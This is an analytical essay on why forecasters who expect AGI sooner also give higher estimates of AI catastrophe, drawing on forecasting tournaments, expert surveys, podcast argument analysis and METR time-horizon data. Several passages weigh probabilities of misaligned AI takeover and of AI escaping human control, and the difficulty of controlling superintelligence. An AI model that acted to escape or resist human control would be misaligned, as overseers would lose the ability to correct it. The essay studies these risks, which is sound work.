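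Real experimental results may do more than hypothetical ones to narrow disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial in which the organisation Active Site tested whether language models helped novices do molecular biology lab work. After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably. Some of them may just have moved towards the average, but four months of argument in the XPT had narrowed disagreement much less. However, nobody can run a trial on whether AGI would escape human control.

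### Beliefs that could produce both estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement in its 2023 project to four beliefs. The camps differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in all relevant fields, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

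A belief can explain why early dates and high risk estimates go together only if it affects both. Doubts about how society would respond raise a risk estimate but aren't a reason to expect AI sooner. The belief that present methods are enough to produce AGI is a better candidate. People who hold it will expect AGI fairly soon, and may also fear it more, because engineers train present systems on data without specifying their goals and can't easily check what goals the training has produced.

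Field asked AI experts about this belief and several related ones. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
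| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were the only group that leaned towards thinking existing methods could produce AGI, and they were by far the most worried, as the rival explanation predicts. But only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and comparing professions can't show whether the belief and the worry go together among people in the same job.

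Field suspected that many sceptics didn't know the arguments. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Unfamiliarity may well explain the views of many machine-learning researchers, but not those of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who had studied the arguments closely.

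Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took a much larger sample of arguments from public debate. They used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two models independently divided each argument into premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

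The researchers paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. They looked for contradictory premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
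|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the remainder. Nearly two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what causes what or what will happen, which is good evidence that optimists and pessimists hold different object-level beliefs. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as whether AI is a designed object that its makers can anticipate and control, or a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. That difference could affect estimates of both timelines and risk, since abilities that nobody designed might arrive early and be hard to control.

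One of the optimists' most common arguments, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. These speakers gave a late arrival date as a reason to expect low risk. If this was their actual reasoning, part of the link between timeline and risk estimates is direct, and a common cause isn't needed to explain that part.

The podcast also provides a rough test of whether the camps reason differently. If pessimists relied on mechanisms and optimists on the record, pessimists should have used more causal premises and fewer factual ones than optimists. Koçak and colleagues found that, within a topic, the two sides used a similar mix of premises. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, only about 7% more than the 5.47 for optimistic ones.

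This weakens the common-cause explanation less than it first appears to. The method breaks down speakers' arguments, and someone who distrusts long arguments may never say so on a podcast. She will just find one of the premises unconvincing, and the models will represent this as a disagreement about causes. A factual premise can also be either a base rate or a detail about how a chip works. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their premises, and they note that people's public arguments may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

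### Whether style produces the beliefs

Reasoning style could still be the deeper cause if it determines which beliefs about AI people accept. How much of the link it could explain in this way depends on how closely style and belief are related. Suppose a single belief is the only reason that dates and risk estimates correlate, and style influences them only through that belief. Let a be the correlation between style and the belief, and b the correlation between the belief and each estimate. Then:

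correlation between dates and risk estimates = b²

part of that correlation due to style = a² × b²

Style's share of the link is therefore a². If style and the belief correlate at 0.5, style explains a quarter of the link. For style to explain half, the correlation would have to be about 0.71, which would be very high for a general habit of thought and an opinion on one subject. Nobody has measured this correlation, but style could influence beliefs about AI and still explain only a small part of the link.

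Some of Field's respondents did reject arguments because of their method. He randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that describes very capable AI arriving in the near future. One respondent objected that nobody can predict the future from a trend, or he would have made a fortune on the stock market. He wrote that, by the same logic, transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another compared his passage with Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from the number of transistors on a chip. Both seem to have rejected a claim about AI because they distrusted trend extrapolation on any subject.

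The four passages made little difference. Respondents who read a warning about AI changed their opinions about as much as those who read a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Field took this as a sign that their worldviews were settled, but the evidence is weak, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, and few people would change their minds about human extinction after reading for five minutes.

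Specific arguments can sometimes change specific beliefs. One superforecaster in the XPT met a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. The superforecaster recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. The superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become, and the participant's view of that question depended on this technical point.

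Beliefs about AI can also change a person's risk estimate a great deal while their style stays the same. In its 2026 survey of LEAP's experts, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each expert's estimate of AI catastrophe with their estimate of catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 30% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progressed slowly, and 67% if it progressed rapidly. The same people answered both times, so only the assumption about AI can explain the difference.

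The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for other dangers. This correlation is the best evidence for a cause more general than beliefs about AI. A belief that present methods will produce AGI would explain it only if people also expected AI to make those other dangers worse.

Some risk estimates may depend little on either style or beliefs about AI. The XPT's background material listed seven earlier estimates and surveys of AI risk, and four of the figures were exactly 5%. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that others had been unwilling to go above the highest estimates in the material. Another recalled that about one in eight members of his group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's argument and filled in their own numbers. Such anchoring could bring the risk estimates of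 people with different styles closer together, but it wouldn't explain why those with higher estimates also gave earlier dates.

### When the conclusion comes first

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project suggested that people worried about AI may rely on theory only because they are predicting a break with precedent. The reader called this reliance a "structural side effect" of their position.

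If this is right, people should argue from theory whenever they predict a break with the past, on any subject. The podcast debate about jobs fits this. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists mostly cited history, with 17 speakers arguing that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work. Some pessimists replied that AI is different because it can do the thinking as well. As in the debate about extinction, the people who expected a break argued from a mechanism while those who expected continuity cited the record. But we would see the same pattern if a preference for mechanisms had led people to expect a break, so we can't tell from this example whether the preference or the expectation came first.

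Reverse causation is more plausible for risk estimates than for dates. By 2026, people could support an early date with several years of measured progress, so someone who moved from a late date to an early one after 2022 need not have changed how she reasoned. By then, superforecasters were also giving earlier dates than experts. There is still no record of AI catastrophes, so anyone who predicts one has to rely on theory or a loose analogy. Someone who became convinced that AI would kill everyone would have to defend a theoretical argument, even if she had always distrusted such arguments.

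Karger and colleagues provide some indirect support by suggesting that XPT participants were looking for confirmation of their views. People looking for confirmation will use a base rate when it helps them and a mechanism when it doesn't, as both camps did in the 2023 project. Their style of argument would then be weak evidence of how they formed their opinions.

The strongest objection is that people who trust long arguments presumably find the case for AI catastrophe more convincing when they first hear it. Style and belief could also influence each other. A person might accept the case because she likes careful arguments, then grow more dismissive of historical comparisons because she keeps having to answer them.

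People might pick up both the style and the conclusion from a community they belong to. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT suggested this in a comment on the same summary. He wrote that people in academic philosophy constantly meet arguments that convince only their authors, and that he had learned not to put much faith in them. He wondered whether people learn the opposite on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI discuss it, because its members take arguments just as seriously but do reach agreement on some large questions. If so, membership would be the common cause, because members would pick up confidence in arguments along with early dates and high risk estimates. He also thought that the forum's members might agree because they have similar personalities.

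### People who break the pattern

Individual exceptions do little damage to a common cause, because even a fairly strong correlation leaves room for many of them. If two quantities follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the share of people who are above the median on one and below it on the other is:

arccos(r) / π

Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, early dates and high risk estimates had a correlation of 0.25. At that strength, about 42% of people would combine an early date with a lower risk estimate than most, or a late date with a higher one. Even if reasoning style had a correlation of 0.7 with risk estimates, a quarter of people would have a risk estimate on the opposite side of the median from what their style predicts. Groups that depart from the prediction are therefore more informative than individuals who do.

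Samotsvety (2022) published forecasts from such a group. Eleven members took part, and most of the group's members had earned their places through accurate predictions on public forecasting sites. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. They also calculated separate figures for the five people who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

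| Forecast | All eleven | The five less engaged in effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |

The figures for takeover and for transformative AI assume that no earlier catastrophe prevents such systems from being built.

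Even the five less engaged members were far more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. They gave a higher chance of transformative AI by 2100 than the whole group did, but a much lower chance of takeover. This suggests that ties to effective altruism affect risk estimates more than timeline estimates, though with only five people, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Samotsvety's 38% is more than six times the 6% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave on a similar question. Both groups had strong forecasting records and assumed AGI by 2070. Both had studied Carlsmith's argument, which Samotsvety discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. Unlike the superforecasters' question, Samotsvety's set no deadline for the catastrophe and included any that AI might cause, even if people remained in control of it. Those differences might explain some of the gap but probably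 not all of it.

Nobody measured the style of either group, so we can't conclude that style doesn't matter. Samotsvety's members may reason from base rates but hold different beliefs about AI, which would count against the common-cause explanation. Or they may be good forecasters who also trust multi-step arguments. In that case, a strong forecasting record would be a poor indicator of style, and the XPT would be weaker evidence for the explanation because its comparison of superforecasters with experts would not be a comparison of styles.

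Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. According to AI 2027, he ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform. He had expected his colleagues to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's argument, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070.

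People who expect AI fairly soon and think it safe are harder to document, because surveys usually report the two answers separately. At least one member of Samotsvety came close. The group's lowest estimate of takeover by 2100 was 3%, and every member gave transformative AI by 2100 at least a 45% chance, so whoever gave the 3% must have thought that transformative AI would lead to a takeover no more than about 7% of the time. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project are a more extreme example. They thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, and a belief that people will keep control of capable machines would explain their low risk estimates.

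Sceptics who argue from first principles are easy to find. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, according to Field. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he reasoned that each person's AI assistant would block attempts at manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also reasoned that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. His one historical argument was that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Other optimists on the podcast argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

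XPT teams that doubted extinction reasoned about mechanisms too. One argued that an AGI would have no more reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, because neither could threaten it. Worried people make the same kind of claim about what an AGI would want when they argue that it would seek power.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, one of the highest estimates anyone has given, and he supports it partly with a base rate. He argued on the podcast that controlling a superintelligence forever would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. His argument depends on the unstated premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, which makes the base rate of success zero.

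Few people on either side seem to have systematically derived a risk estimate from reference classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected possible reference classes for the danger from superhuman AGI and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried this before. If he was right, most sceptics who appealed to the outside view had not worked out what it implied. Their low estimates probably came from a general sense of how the world works or from particular beliefs about AI.

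## Which way of reasoning has forecast AI better so far?

If people who reason in one way have forecast AI more accurately than others, that is some reason to trust their timelines and risk estimates. It is a weaker reason to trust the risk estimates, because the only AI forecasts that can be scored so far are about test results, revenue and similar matters. Nobody seems to have scored AI forecasts by reasoning style. The existing records compare superforecasters with experts, or human forecasts with simple formulas, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning style.

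### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known study of reasoning style and accuracy was about politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Most deadlines were between one and ten years away.

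Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each person on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, to "foxes", who draw on many considerations and don't fully trust any of them. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality. They occasionally foresaw an upheaval that others missed, but they raised many false alarms. Even the foxes didn't clearly beat crude rules that extended past trends.

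Tetlock's scale measures something closer to Karnofsky's cluster thinking than to a preference for base rates. A fox can use several causal arguments and check them against one another. A forecaster who applied a single reference class to everything would be a hedgehog. If a sceptic counts it against the case for AI catastrophe that it is one big theory, the same objection applies to the idea that AI is always overhyped.

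The finding also comes from a narrow range of subjects. Elections, wars and growth rates usually change little within a few years, which favours cautious forecasters. The same is true of the American intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011 to 2015, where the first superforecasters became known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that tournament showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify individuals and methods that substantially outperform a baseline. However, the tournament did not test anyone's forecasts about a new technology decades ahead.

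### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI, and on all four AI did better than either group had thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
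| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

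2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But they weren't independent, because they all resulted from the same general improvement in language models. If they count as a single event, the ratio is 24.6 / 9.7, or about 2.5. Someone who first thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favour the experts by between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably nearer the lower figure.

The experts' greater knowledge of AI could by itself explain their lead, so the lead doesn't show that first-principles reasoning forecasts better. The participants most worried about AI had made almost the same short-run forecasts as the least worried, so the more accurate group was the experts, not the people who fear catastrophe.

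On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. A general expectation of slow change could explain the superforecasters' forecasts in both fields. However, different experts answered the AI and climate questions, and specialists of any kind may be optimistic about the technology they study.

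Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

An earlier set of contests also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but accounts differ on which group did better. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, collected forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, progress was faster than nearly everyone expected. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on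 the public forecasting site Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from the same contests that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

### Competing with simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

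The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule, which is the purest form of the expectation that the world changes slowly, had a good record across the 38 questions but must have failed badly on the ones about AI, since it would have kept every benchmark score at its 2022 level and ruled out a gold medal.

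Trend extrapolation has the best record of any single method at forecasting AI, but neither first-principles nor reference-class reasoners can easily claim it as their own, and nobody can use it to forecast extinction.

### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

If one style of reasoning made people more accurate and also raised or lowered their risk estimates, accuracy on the resolved questions should predict those estimates. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

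This rules out a strong connection but not a modest one. Suppose reasoning style has a correlation of 0.7 with risk estimates. If it also had a correlation of 0.7 with accuracy, risk estimates and accuracy would correlate at 0.49, which the institute would have noticed. If style had a correlation of only 0.2 with accuracy, they would correlate at 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so 0.14 could easily be mistaken for no correlation. Accuracy scores based on a few dozen questions are also noisy, which would shrink the observed correlation further.

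The result fits the common-cause explanation, as long as neither style is much better at short-run forecasting. It also means that the dispute can't be settled by finding out who forecasts well and adopting their view of AI risk.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Since 2025, forecasters have paid more attention to METR's time horizon than to any other measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

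P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both horizons describe the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

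When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, the record had already passed the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two.

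The forecasters apparently projected from the wrong period of the trend. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 135 days during 2025. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, the slower rate gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters expected. The faster rate gives about 5.5 hours. XPT participants had also disagreed in 2022 about whether to project from recent progress or take a longer view, and so far the recent trend has predicted better.

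METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy, and METR had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are probably for the 50% horizon, so they can't be compared directly with the LEAP forecasts. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from its level in May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what the experts and superforecasters expected.

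People who study AI trends for a living were also too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, and she had added some hours in case the recent trend continued. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The November figure, a working week of about 40 hours, is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess.

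Whether the time horizon is a reliable measure is a separate question. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those task times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, and the lack of any slowdown since then more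 impressive.

### Other forecasts that events have tested

The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a scoring of LEAP in 2026. The nearest thing is by Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI and had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened:

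| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

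Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was further off. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He chose which questions to discuss, and he has an interest in showing that people who expected fast progress were right, but selection alone would be hard pressed to produce errors this large. Superforecasters were marginally ahead of the experts on the time horizon, so they did not lag on every question.

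Specialist knowledge did not prevent very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

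First-principles arguments have sometimes erred in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. He thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by about August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies did expand it, but Greenblatt reported that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. A year later he was too cautious. He had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial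 acceleration.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, went furthest in combining trends with a causal story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, then raised this to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. They had also expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. They were grading themselves, but their figures imply that they overestimated the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, while Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low by factors of at least 2.9 and 2.3.

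The forecasters who took recent trends seriously, with or without a theory to explain them, have predicted AI capabilities most accurately. Those who relied on the history of AI hype or expected little to change did badly. Those who reasoned from mechanisms to predict a sudden jump in 2025 also did badly, though their errors were smaller.

### From benchmark scores to catastrophe

One reason to apply this record to risk estimates is that superforecasters who underestimated progress probably expected dangerous systems too late. Correcting their dates would still leave their risk estimates far below the experts'. If the XPT's superforecasters adopted the AI experts' probability of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 would rise from 0.38% to only about 0.6%.

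A stronger argument is that the errors discredit one reason for dismissing the danger. Anyone who gave catastrophe a tiny probability because the world never changes that fast has now repeatedly seen part of it do so. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also credits some forecasters with predicting misalignment through conceptual reasoning. If that is right, first-principles reasoning has had some success in forecasting the risk as well as capabilities.

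But Nardo mainly argues that this record won't carry over to future forecasts, because politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and the same people have forecast those much less well. Her example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then work as agents, but got most of its political and cultural predictions wrong. In the Good Judgment exercise, superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether people would lose control after serious accidents. That depends on how governments and companies respond, which benchmarks don't measure.

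The sceptics' expectations about society have held up better than their expectations about AI. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, although people worried about AI safety have cited it as evidence that disaster is near.

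Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do outside them. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of 9 and 16 minutes for everyday work. According to Faisal, extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer.

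These gaps are a reason to expect AI to transform the economy later than the benchmarks suggest, but they are less reassuring about catastrophe. AI research includes a lot of programming that can be checked automatically, and models are strongest at that kind of work. In September, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. The worst scenarios may require automating only part of that research. Models' judgement is also improving. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while by November the best was "borderline above the bar".

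Waiting for more results will not quickly show which risk estimate is better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI will not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If humanity survives, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence for either. Telling the two estimates apart would take something like 100 independent dangers of the same kind. The chance that all 100 would pass harmlessly is 68% if each carried a 0.38% risk, and 5% if each carried a 3% risk.

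Forecasts of dates are easier to test. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't.
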